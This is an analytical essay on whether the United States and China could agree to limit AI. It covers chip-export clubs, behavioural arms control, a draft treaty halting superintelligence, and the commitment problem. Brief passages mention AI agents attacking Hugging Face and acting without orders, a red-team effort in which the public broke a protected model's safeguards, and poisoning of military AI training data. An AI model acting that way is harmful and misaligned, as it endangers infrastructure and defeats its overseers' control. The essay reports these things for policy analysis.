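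Belfield takes this design from Article III of the NPT, which bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to countries without IAEA safeguards. The International AI Agency would do the IAEA's job, including its second task of spreading the technology's benefits. The design also shares the NPT's least popular feature, the division between haves and have-nots, which Belfield expects countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent.

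He also expects China to stay outside at first, because of general hostility between the two countries, Chinese anger at the export controls and American fear of espionage. Beijing would then see the club as much like the existing controls. Belfield replies that the controls cut China off from advanced chips altogether, while the club would at least offer a way to regain access.

Admitting China to Belfield's club would raise the commitment problem, because China might build up its industry with foreign equipment and then leave. A draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that argues against building superintelligence, deals with this by restricting chipmaking machines more tightly than chips. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but a factory can go on producing them for much longer. The same rule in the club would let China buy advanced chips but keep it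 dependent on foreign suppliers, and that dependence may be what Beijing most wants to escape.

American policy has moved some way towards a club, but a different one. Washington has brought together a group of countries around the AI supply chain, called Pax Silica. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, the group chooses members more for what they can contribute, and it focuses less than Biden's policies did on restricting access to frontier AI and more on making deals.

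Any such club needs chips that its customers cannot get elsewhere. In 2024 Belfield was confident that customers had no other source, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or friendly countries. By comparison, each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He thought China was years, if not decades, from replacing the chip companies.

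But China can weaken the club without matching the best American chips if it offers customers enough computing power without the inspections. NDTV reports that China still lags in chip production, but that Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government and Washington scrambled to make a counter-offer. A seller competing for a customer cannot easily insist on inspections. The nuclear suppliers limited this problem by including the Soviet Union from the start, so that buyers could not simply turn to Moscow for easier terms. If Chinese chips become good enough for most buyers, a chip club will need Beijing to join and enforce the same conditions.

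## The case that agreement with China is still possible, from hotlines to a treaty

Rivals can still make an agreement if both want to avoid the same outcome. The United States and China would both lose if a nuclear war started by accident or if somebody built an AI system that nobody could control. People who think agreement with China is still possible rely on this shared interest more than on trust or any change in China's aims. Some of them want modest measures such as rules of conduct and better communication, mostly between armed forces, while the more ambitious want a verified limit on the development of AI itself.

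The argument from shared loss is much older than modern AI. Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, trace it to the early Cold War, when the economist Thomas Schelling made the superpowers' common interest in avoiding unintended nuclear war central to arms control theory. They see the same interest in the war in Ukraine, where NATO had not openly joined the fighting and Russia had not attacked NATO.

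The risk of a shared disaster does not always make restraint rational. Suppose a government thinks that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise let whoever built it dominate the world. It should want a treaty that stopped both countries. But if it expects its rival to carry on in secret, holding back leaves the 10% risk in place and adds the risk of domination. The same fear can therefore lead to a treaty or to a race, depending on whether each side can check on the other. Only a government that was nearly certain of disaster would have no reason to cheat. Nuclear war is a simpler case, because both governments already believe they would lose.

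### Rules of conduct

Ulrich Kühn directs an arms control programme at the University of Hamburg, and Heather Williams directs the Project on Nuclear Issues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. They declare classical nuclear arms control "dead". There are now three major nuclear rivals instead of two, AI may not suit the old kind of regulation, and a divided US Congress makes it hard for any president to conclude and keep a treaty. China also has a tradition of military secrecy, and scholars they cite believe Beijing sees American offers of bilateral talks as a way to weaken its nuclear deterrent.

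Kühn and Williams therefore propose behavioural arms control, in the form of informal steps that restrain the actions most likely to escalate a conflict. Governments would make declarations, jointly or separately, instead of negotiating a treaty. The model is a set of pledges from the end of the Cold War, in which Washington and Moscow each announced cuts to their short-range nuclear weapons. Their proposals for the United States and China include the following:

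- Neither country hands decisions about nuclear weapons to AI systems without human oversight.
- Neither launches cyberattacks on the other's nuclear command systems, or attacks its early-warning satellites, early in a crisis. They might also spare ports, power grids and hospitals.
- Each notifies the other before it launches a ballistic missile, as China and Russia already do.
- Both stop testing missiles that travel through low orbit to strike from an unexpected direction, a capability that China demonstrated in 2021.
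- Officials explain their nuclear doctrines to each other in person.

China might accept such rules because they don't begin with verified limits on its arsenal, which it refuses to discuss. It takes part in more than a dozen multilateral arms control and non-proliferation regimes, so Kühn and Williams conclude that it objects to particular topics and formats rather than to arms control itself. They also expect the prospect of status to attract China. Summits with Washington showed that the Soviet Union was a great power, and Beijing wants similar recognition, especially from developing countries. China's rise helps here, since a rising country has more to gain from recognition than one that already has it.

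The first of these proposals became policy seven months after the paper came out, when Biden and Xi made their promise about human control of nuclear weapons. Their promise shows that modest agreements are possible, but such agreements may change little. Kühn and Williams want rules that impose meaningful constraints, and a promise that nobody can check does so only if each government has its own reasons to keep it. Both governments probably do, because no leader wants to lose control of a nuclear arsenal to a machine, in which case the promise mainly reassures the other side.

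Kühn and Williams themselves raise the harder problem of who decides what counts as responsible. The United States and its allies have led most of the recent initiatives, including a 2023 declaration on military AI that almost 50 states had endorsed by the end of that year. China may see these initiatives as serving American interests. It has also shown little enthusiasm for rules on managing crises, such as the safety rules for warships meeting at sea that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1972. China replies to similar ideas that preventing crises should come before managing them, which is its way of objecting to American naval missions in the waters around it. The two countries' shared interest in avoiding a collision between warships does not settle which of them should stay away.

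### Military uses of AI that states could limit

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a shorter version of the CNAS report, Lamberth and Scharre assess which military uses of AI states could prohibit. They apply the report's conditions for successful arms control, such as limited military value, clear rules and verifiability. Armed forces must also be able to follow a rule in practice.

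Clear lines matter most in wartime, and complete bans have survived war better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. Maritime law once required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking the ship, which exposed the submarine to attack by even lightly armed merchant ships. Britain and Germany both avoided bombing each other's cities at the start of the Second World War. In August 1940, German bombers strayed off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and Hitler began the Blitz.

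These cases are a problem for behavioural arms control, since many of its rules depend on circumstances. A rule about cyberattacks early in a crisis may well serve its purpose of helping to prevent a war, but the record gives much less reason to expect it to hold once fighting starts.

CNAS gives several tentative examples of AI rules that might meet the conditions. States that feared swarms of small drones hunting people could ban all small armed drones, because nobody can tell from outside which ones carry advanced software. States could also agree on how uncrewed warships must behave near other vessels, or on how armed autonomous machines should signal that they are about to use more force. Other countries could observe whether the machines followed these rules, and each navy could still write its own software.

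The drone example has become less convincing because small armed drones are now central to the war in Ukraine, and few armies would give them up. Lamberth and Scharre had already noted that a weapon may be easier to ban before armed forces depend on it.

Early bans are hard to design because nobody knows how the technology will develop. An 1899 agreement outlawed poison gas in projectiles, so Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 and stayed technically within the rules. The more successful ban on blinding lasers avoids such loopholes by forbidding any laser weapon designed to blind people, regardless of the laser's power. For AI, a rule about purpose would stay relevant as the technology changed but would be hard to verify in software, while a rule about technical details, such as a limit on training compute, would be easier to verify but might soon be out of date.

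### Separating military AI from civilian AI

The rules discussed so far cover weapons and military operations, and none would stop a company from training a more capable general-purpose model. Contributors to the Perry World House and RAND collection doubt that traditional arms control could solve that larger problem and look for alternatives. In their chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that military and civilian AI are so closely integrated that inspectors would have to look into both a country's military secrets and its economic ones.

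One proposal is to make military and civilian AI easier to tell apart before trying to control either. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would require military systems to carry a verifiable watermark, run on different hardware or follow distinct safety procedures. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments could pay more for compliant products and shut other suppliers out of their markets.

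This scheme is a clever way around the trade-off between transparency and security, but Beijing would have to reverse its policy of military-civil fusion. The scheme also does little about a civilian model that escapes its developer's control.

The contributors disagree about whether slowing AI development would make the world safer. Miles Brundage argues that competition drives companies and countries to neglect safety, and calls for common standards, with verification and incentives to comply. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty in which governments misjudge how close their rivals are to artificial general intelligence, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. If Kreps is right, a treaty that slowed development could prolong the dangerous period, unless its inspections also removed much of the uncertainty.

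### A verified halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed plan from the ambitious group. Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a full draft text in November 2025. They argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system share human aims, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, for decades if necessary.

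China is essential to their plan. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together and ignored everyone else, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Washington and Beijing would therefore start the agreement and use their combined influence to bring in other countries.

The draft limits training by the number of calculations a developer uses:

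- Below 10<sup>22</sup> calculations, developers can train models freely.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, they must show reviewers their code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10<sup>24</sup>, training is illegal, although the agreement's technical body can make exceptions for safe purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars.
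- Models that already exist can stay in use, but nobody may train them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> calculations.

These limits are very strict. The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, a hundredth of the level above which Belfield's chip club would have regulated them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10<sup>24</sup> by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues defend setting the limit below the largest existing runs by citing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

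The draft's chip rules are meant to make these limits enforceable. Within 120 days, each member would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Sixteen H100s could perform 10<sup>22</sup> calculations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, which makes an illegal training run on one small undeclared cluster impractical. Companies could keep their large data centres as long as inspectors could continuously verify how they used the chips.

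The draft also contains a non-proliferation regime. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but outsiders normally could not buy chips or the machines that make them. Even members would need American and Chinese consent to sell chipmaking machines to each other. This resembles Belfield's club, except that China would help run it from the start.

The draft also restricts research, because compute limits become less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer who stayed within the limit could, after five years, train a model as capable as one that would take 243 times as much compute today. A single invention can also have a large effect. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

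Members would therefore restrict research into more powerful AI chips, better ways of training general-purpose models, and ways of spreading training across many small sites. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. They concede that a few people working on an unfamiliar approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

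### What happens when somebody cheats

The United States and China would initially be the only members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement by consensus. Each could also veto decisions by the technical body that administers the rules. Medium-sized training runs would need permission from both countries' inspectors, so an official from either country could stop a project by a company from the other.

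A member that suspected another of a violation would ask for an explanation, and the other would have to reply within five days. The Council could then call for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to admit inspectors to the site within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could impose more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. These could target members as well as non-members, and members would promise not to retaliate against measured action.

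A challenge inspection needs consensus in the Council, so Beijing could veto an inspection in China and Washington could veto one in the United States, a protection no other country would have. This serious gap would make the agreement much weaker between its two founders than toward third countries. With each other, the founders would have to rely on their own intelligence services and ultimately on force. It is also hard to believe that either nuclear power would accept an attack on its territory simply because it had promised not to consider one provocative.

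Hendrycks and colleagues expect the two countries to threaten sabotage even without a treaty, so the draft treaty may change little in this respect. It would still give them a clearer violation to watch for. A large undeclared group of chips is a better sign of bad intentions than gradual progress in AI research, and a government that sees one has less need to guess what its rival is doing.

Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of the draft agreement. But the draft partly addresses Dodge and Hochberg's complaint that an agreement would let China catch up. The ban would start below the scale of models that both countries have already trained, so China could not lawfully repeat the training runs that produced the best American models. The United States would keep those models but lose most of its chance to build better ones.

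A more serious problem is that the draft may already be out of date. It mostly controls how developers train AI and leaves them fairly free to use the models they have. Scher and colleagues thought this was enough because it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could advance AI research much. They warned that more capable models would require much more invasive controls. If Amodei is right that AI systems now help substantially in building their successors, the draft's controls would have to become more invasive, and both governments would find them harder to accept.

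### How a limit would end

A government is more likely to accept a limit if it knows how it could get out. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, considers this problem for a cap on training compute that China and the members of NATO would sign. He looks at how earlier agreements end, from START I to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and finds that none defines the conditions under which it would have served its purpose and could lapse. They mainly say what happens when a member wants to leave early.

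An agreement to cap AI needs conditions for raising the cap, because its members will eventually want the benefits they are giving up. To write those conditions, they must agree on why they are limiting AI. One government might fear systems that escape human control, while another worries more about military instability or unemployment. They could sign the same cap and later disagree about whether it was safe to raise it.

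Finke judges conditions for ending the cap by whether they reflect the real danger, leave governments enough freedom, are easy to verify and have worked before, in that order of importance. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but reaching it is no evidence of safety, and developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend its last years preparing to race. The absence of AI accidents is weak evidence that more powerful systems would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause accidents.

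Progress in safety research would track the danger best, but it is hard to define. Finke describes an experiment in which testers with strong incentives spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful material. They often succeeded, but none did on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the cap too soon.

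Nobody yet knows when it would be safe to raise the cap, so Finke would give governments five years to find out. The cap would apply from the beginning, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for raising it. If the members could not agree on its proposals after five years, they could extend the cap for two more years or end it. A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre. That would let members respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. If there were no such country, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

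This cap is a much smaller commitment than a halt that might last decades, so a rising power is more likely to accept it. But either China or the United States could end the cap by refusing to extend it. In the fifth year, the country more eager to resume would have the stronger bargaining position.

Finke also assumes that neither side can switch off the other's chips. The great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation is a weak restraint on a government that believes it is about to win the race, so early detection matters even more.

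### Too little or too much

The ambitious group objects mainly that modest steps do not address the source of the danger. If a swarm of American AI agents, like the one that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, broke into Chinese power companies, a hotline would let Washington explain that nobody had ordered the attack, which could prevent a war. It would not stop the agents or slow the development of more capable ones. Scher and colleagues also reject waiting for clearer signs of danger, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

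The modest group can reply that a treaty nobody will sign won't stop the agents either. Kühn and Williams wrote before the 2025 draft appeared, but their reasons for giving up on formal nuclear treaties apply even more strongly to it. The draft would require intrusive inspection in China, which refuses verified limits on its nuclear weapons, and lasting commitment from an American political system that struggles to keep treaties. Both countries would also have to give up something of enormous military and economic value.

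Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist. They think it would appear if leaders understood the danger, but little in 2026 suggests that they do. Trump and China's commerce ministry both attacked even Amodei's much milder plan. Finke reports that in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they would favour a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. The modest approach has had more success, since the two governments agreed in September to open a dialogue on AI.

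The two programmes can also be stages of a single programme. Kühn and Williams hope that informal rules will prepare the way for formal limits, and Scher and colleagues propose a version of their agreement that begins with confidence-building and transparency. Washington and Moscow took a similar path from a hotline to SALT in about a decade. But missile silos did not become harder to count over that decade, whereas Scher and colleagues expect chips to spread and secret data centres to become more likely the longer governments wait.

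## How Beijing sees the question

Chinese leaders often say they want international rules for AI. In their main statements, they ask for a say in writing those rules and for access to the technology, but they do not propose limits on chips or training runs.

### The white paper of November 2025

China's State Council Information Office (2025) set out the government's position in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper with a chapter on outer space, cyberspace and AI. The government wants the United Nations to lead in writing rules for all three fields, with every country taking part and developing countries having more influence. It says that "discriminatory and exclusive rules" made by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universally accepted norms or justify sanctions. The white paper doesn't name the blocs, but its description of the rules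 fits the American-led controls on chip exports.

The part on AI covers only military uses. In it, the government says that humans must control weapons and take final responsibility for them. It promises not to enter an AI arms race but says it will keep modernising its forces according to its own needs. It also opposes "deliberately created sci-tech barriers" because it believes every country has a right to develop and use technology for peaceful purposes.

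This claim resembles the NPT's promise of civilian nuclear technology, but Beijing does not require states to give up anything comparable to the bomb in return for access to AI. It mentions measures to reduce "proliferation risks" without explaining what they are, and it proposes no numerical limits on military AI and no way to verify compliance.

Beijing wants a legally binding treaty against weapons in outer space, and it submitted a draft with Russia in 2008 and a revised one in 2014. It has offered no draft AI treaty for foreign governments to negotiate over, though this may only reflect how new military AI is.

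### The objection to export controls

In September 2026, three US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

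On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

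The exemption helps explain why Beijing calls the controls discriminatory, since the rule treats buyers differently based on where they are headquartered. But all export controls discriminate between buyers, including those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to which China belongs. Beijing therefore accepts some discrimination when it is one of the suppliers. It really objects to controls that other countries designed without it and aimed at it.

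### Why Beijing rejected a slowdown

Two days after Amodei published his call for a slowdown, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. According to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, the ministry wanted AI development to be "open and inclusive". The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China.

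The word "fearmongering" suggests that Amodei exaggerated the danger, but Xi had spoken about it himself two months earlier. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes him on the need to "forestall loss of control". He called for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In November, he told Trump that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). All of these measures are compatible with developing AI as fast as possible.

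It is hard to tell from the September exchange whether Beijing objected to slowing down or to being kept behind, because Amodei proposed both in the same essay. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would ask what cooperation on frontier safety could look like while Washington restricted China's compute.

Articles in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, suggest that Beijing would resist a slowdown even without the chip controls. In May 2026, Yu Xiaohui, head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, cited Xi's view that accelerating AI is a strategic question for China (*Accurately Grasping the Frontiers and Competitive Landscape of AI Development*, Yu 2026).

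In November, the journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the China analyst Matt Sheehan calling this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But *Qiushi* did not call for slowing down, and some readers think the warning was only the journal's own view. The warning is therefore better evidence that Chinese elites can discuss the danger openly than that the government is willing to accept limits.

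### Cross-domain entanglement

Chinese strategists tend to discuss military AI together with satellites, cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. They worry about "cross-domain entanglement", in which military systems in different fields depend on one another so closely that an attack in one can cause a crisis in another. Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, explains this worry in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*.

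His main example is Starlink, the satellite internet network run by the American company SpaceX. It serves civilians, but in a crisis it could also carry military communications and gather intelligence. Satellite internet also connects space to cyberspace, so a hacker who broke into a satellite or its ground station might compromise a country's nuclear command system. The target country might not know who the hacker was or whether they had meant to attack that system.

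AI adds to the confusion. Armed forces might use it to process warnings faster, but an enemy could cause a false alarm by corrupting the AI's training data. AI agents might also take actions nobody ordered. Leaders would have little time to tell whether they faced an attack, an accident or a software error.

Jiang reports that Beijing blames the "unilateralism of specific countries", rather than the technologies themselves, for making these dangers worse. If American conduct is the problem, American restraint in space and cyberspace would seem more useful than a cap on compute. An American negotiator who wanted to discuss only large training runs might therefore find that the Chinese side also wanted to discuss Starlink and Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system. A wider agenda would give the two governments more to trade but also more to disagree about.

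Jiang's proposals mostly aim to prevent accidents. He wants the two countries to reaffirm that humans will control nuclear weapons, and to consider promising not to attack AI systems in each other's nuclear command networks. He also suggests they could ban uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, starting with a promise not to deploy them in places such as the Taiwan Strait. He admits his measures fall far short of credible and verifiable assurances.

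### What Beijing wants from an agreement

Xi wants relations with Washington to rest on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Freezing each country's compute at current levels would protect the American lead better than any other agreement, but it would be hard to reconcile with those principles because it would make China's inferior status official. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty raises the same problem, even though it would give China a veto.

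Beijing also presents itself as a defender of developing countries. The foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said in June that AI "is not the exclusive domain of major countries", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). If Beijing and Washington jointly decided who could buy chips, many developing countries would see this as the kind of exclusive club China says it opposes. Beijing could therefore lose support by joining a ban on selling chips to outsiders, even if it gained equality with the United States.

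**Access to technology.** Supporters of the NPT could tell most countries that they would lose little they needed by giving up nuclear weapons. But Beijing regards AI as central to economic growth, so an agreement that left the chip controls in place would give China little economic reason to sign.

Beijing sees AI partly as a matter of regime security and control of information. In the white paper, the government defends "cyber sovereignty", a state's right to govern the networks and data on its own territory. It also says that no country should use information technology to promote "peaceful evolution", the Party's name for Western attempts to change China's political system gradually. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has described misuse of AI as a risk to political security and ideological stability, according to *China Responds*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg.

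The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so negotiators could agree that "AI safety" matters while having different dangers in mind. An American might mean a model that escapes its developer's control, while a Chinese official might mean one that spreads forbidden political ideas. Inspection would be even harder, because foreign inspectors who examined a Chinese company's training data might also learn how the Party controls information.

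But Beijing's concern with control gives it a reason to fear AI that nobody can control. It already regulates Chinese AI companies strictly, so it might find it easier to enforce limits on them than Washington would on American companies. Vesti.bg reports that Chinese leaders treat regulation at home and competition abroad as separate matters and are reluctant to accept outside limits on development. Beijing may therefore object more to foreign supervision than to regulation itself.

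A country that is behind may not want its rival to know how far behind it is, or which of its facilities would be most damaging to lose. Nuclear weapons raise the same worry. Sinification's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* reports that Chinese scholars fear Washington may not accept China's ability to retaliate, and might therefore consider striking first. Similarly, an inventory of AI data centres could reassure Washington that China was obeying a limit, but also give it a list of targets.

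This reluctance might fade if China caught up, because it would then have less weakness to hide. But parity alone may not make a secretive government open, since Soviet leaders allowed extensive inspections only many years after reaching it.

### Disagreements among Chinese experts

Chinese experts disagree about how useful the nuclear comparison is. In *Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy* (2025), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue that it misleads in two ways. They say that comparing AI and nuclear technology as disruptive technologies hides real differences in how they work and affect the world, and that treating the United States and China like the United States and the Soviet Union leaves out everyone else.

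Jiang relies much more on nuclear experience. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that he and the American scholar Melanie Sisson jointly call for explicit red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. The two positions are partly compatible, because Jiang is mainly concerned with nuclear risks from AI, while Su and Jia discuss AI in general. Their argument is stronger against a treaty that regulates chips like missiles than against a hotline.

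Yu emphasizes acceleration, but Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told an interviewer from the Party newspaper *People's Daily* that safety should come first in superintelligence. *China Daily* published excerpts as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with the phrase "Better slow than sorry" in the headline.

Part of this disagreement may be about what AI will become. The LessWrong post gives its author's impression that Chinese AI companies take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. If Chinese leaders think the same, the case for a halt will do little to persuade them. In *Beyond Dualism* (2025), Qi Haotian of Peking University sorts relations between countries over AI by how serious a risk is and how easily people can identify it. According to Qi, when governments disagree about how serious a risk is, they also differ in how willing they are to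 cooperate and what precautions they take.

Shared definitions could reduce some of these differences and make violations easier to recognise, though they would not make either government less interested in winning. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since 2019. Each side has also published three reports on the meaning of AI terms, according to *AI Development, Application and Governance in China and the United States* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Jiang wants the governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that neither can use the phrase to justify more machine autonomy than the other would accept.

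Experts who favour cooperation usually want China to strengthen itself as well. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *The Impact of US AI Militarization on China-US Strategic Stability*, urge China to greatly improve its ability to fight with AI and also to promote a global framework for military AI. In *Beyond the "Thucydides Trap"?*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University takes a similar position on AI in general, advising China to improve its own technology while taking part in global governance. She describes the US-China relationship as "symbiotic competition", in which shared risks and connected supply chains restrain conflict. This combination suggests that even supporters of AI governance in China may oppose an agreement that stops Chinese development. It doesn't prove bad faith, since Washington has often pursued talks and weapons together too.

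### Does the United Nations constrain China too?

Imran Khalid, an analyst writing in Foreign Policy In Focus, interprets the white paper as "a power play in the language of equity". China has a veto in the UN Security Council and support from many developing countries. By insisting that rules be made through the United Nations, it can deny legitimacy to smaller groups that the West prefers, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate export controls. He thinks the resulting rules could also hold back American companies while China pursues military-civil fusion.

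On this view, Beijing's position carries little risk for China. It can call for universal rules knowing that nearly 200 governments are unlikely to agree quickly on anything strict. If a proposal did threaten Chinese interests, China could withhold its consent. It can also criticise export controls as illegitimate because they lack universal support.

Beijing replies that Washington exempts itself from the restraint it asks of others. In the white paper, the government accuses "a certain country" of attacking other nations' critical infrastructure in cyberspace. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security claimed to have evidence of a long-running American cyberattack on the centre that keeps China's official time, according to Jiang. When a journalist asked in March 2026 about reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI, a defence ministry spokesman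 insisted on human control of weapons, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

Each side's criticism of the other can be true. American inconsistency gives other countries a good reason to want broader rules, but it does not show that China would obey them. Accepting a rule that limited something it wanted to do would be better evidence of Beijing's sincerity. Jiang and Sisson's proposals include protections for energy, finance and healthcare systems, which would restrict hackers working for either government. Washington accuses China of several large hacking campaigns, so such a rule could require Beijing to give something up. The proposals had no official endorsement when the two scholars published them in September.

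## Whether a rising power accepts limits

A government can want rules for AI and still refuse to accept them while its position is improving. Political scientists have identified fairly precisely when this commitment problem prevents an agreement.

### How the commitment problem works

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight. War destroys things that both sides want, so both would nearly always be better off with some division of what they are fighting over. Fearon gave two main reasons why they may still fail to agree on one. They may disagree about who is stronger, because each has reason to hide or exaggerate its strength. Even if they understand each other perfectly, they may be unable to rely on a bargain, because one of them will later be strong enough to demand a better one.

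This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Before the First World War, Russia was growing stronger, and Germany and Austria-Hungary were tempted to fight it while they still could. Russian leaders might have wished to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans. Fearon thinks such a promise was not worth proposing, because everyone could see that a stronger Russia would ask for more, whatever its leaders intended in 1914.

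Suppose two countries compete for a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they race, the rising country would win 0.3 of the prize in the first period and 0.5 in the second, and racing would reduce each country's gain by 0.05 a period. They could instead agree by treaty to stop racing and divide the prize.

| What the rising country does | Now | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
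| Accepts a freeze at 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Races, with a 20% chance of losing its whole later share | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Accepts a treaty share that grows to 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

The rising country refuses the freeze because it would save 0.05 in each period but lose 0.2 of the later prize. It could change its mind if it thought racing carried at least a 20% chance of losing its whole later share, perhaps because somebody builds an AI system that nobody can control. Racing would then be worth no more to it than the freeze. It could also accept a deal that let its share grow to 0.47. Both countries would then do better than by racing, and the leading country would get 1.23 in total instead of 1.10.

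If the offer were slightly worse, with a later share of 0.42, the rising country would still sign, since 0.72 is more than 0.70. But it would break the treaty in the second period, because racing would then bring it 0.45. The rising country therefore cannot credibly promise to accept less than 0.45 later, and the leading country knows this before it signs.

The rising country also has to trust the leader to hand over the larger share when the time comes. In most bargains the leader would have little choice, since its rival would by then be strong enough to take that share anyway. But compute is both a source of strength and part of what the treaty divides, so a country that stops building data centres may never become strong enough to claim what it was promised. Fearon describes a similar worry in Finland in 1939, when Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. Finnish leaders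 refused largely because they thought he would use the islands to press for more.

The leader could also use force to stop its rival's rise. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that this becomes attractive when power shifts quickly and by a large amount. A leader that cares enough about the future compares what it would lose by waiting with what a war would destroy. If the example continued for many periods after the shift from 0.3 to 0.5, the leader would attack when war destroyed less than a sixth of the prize. Fearon adds that such a leader fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the rival is stronger, even if it never expects the rival to attack.

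This argument helps explain why Washington likes less destructive ways of slowing China's rise, such as export controls. It does not predict that the United States will attack China, because a war between nuclear powers would destroy far more than a sixth of whatever was in dispute. Fearon also points out that a rising state may gain by limiting its own strength if that prevents an attack. This gives some theoretical support to the hope of Hendrycks and colleagues that threats of sabotage could lead both countries to accept inspections.

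Ford warns that a rising power may welcome a treaty, but he means one that lets it grow in peace. A rising power would lose from a treaty that stopped its growth, so China could be eager for talks and hotlines and still reject a cap on compute.

### Japan accepts an inferior ratio, then leaves

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the clearest case of a rising power accepting limits that kept it behind. It limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan's naval staff had wanted 70% of the American figure and got 60%.

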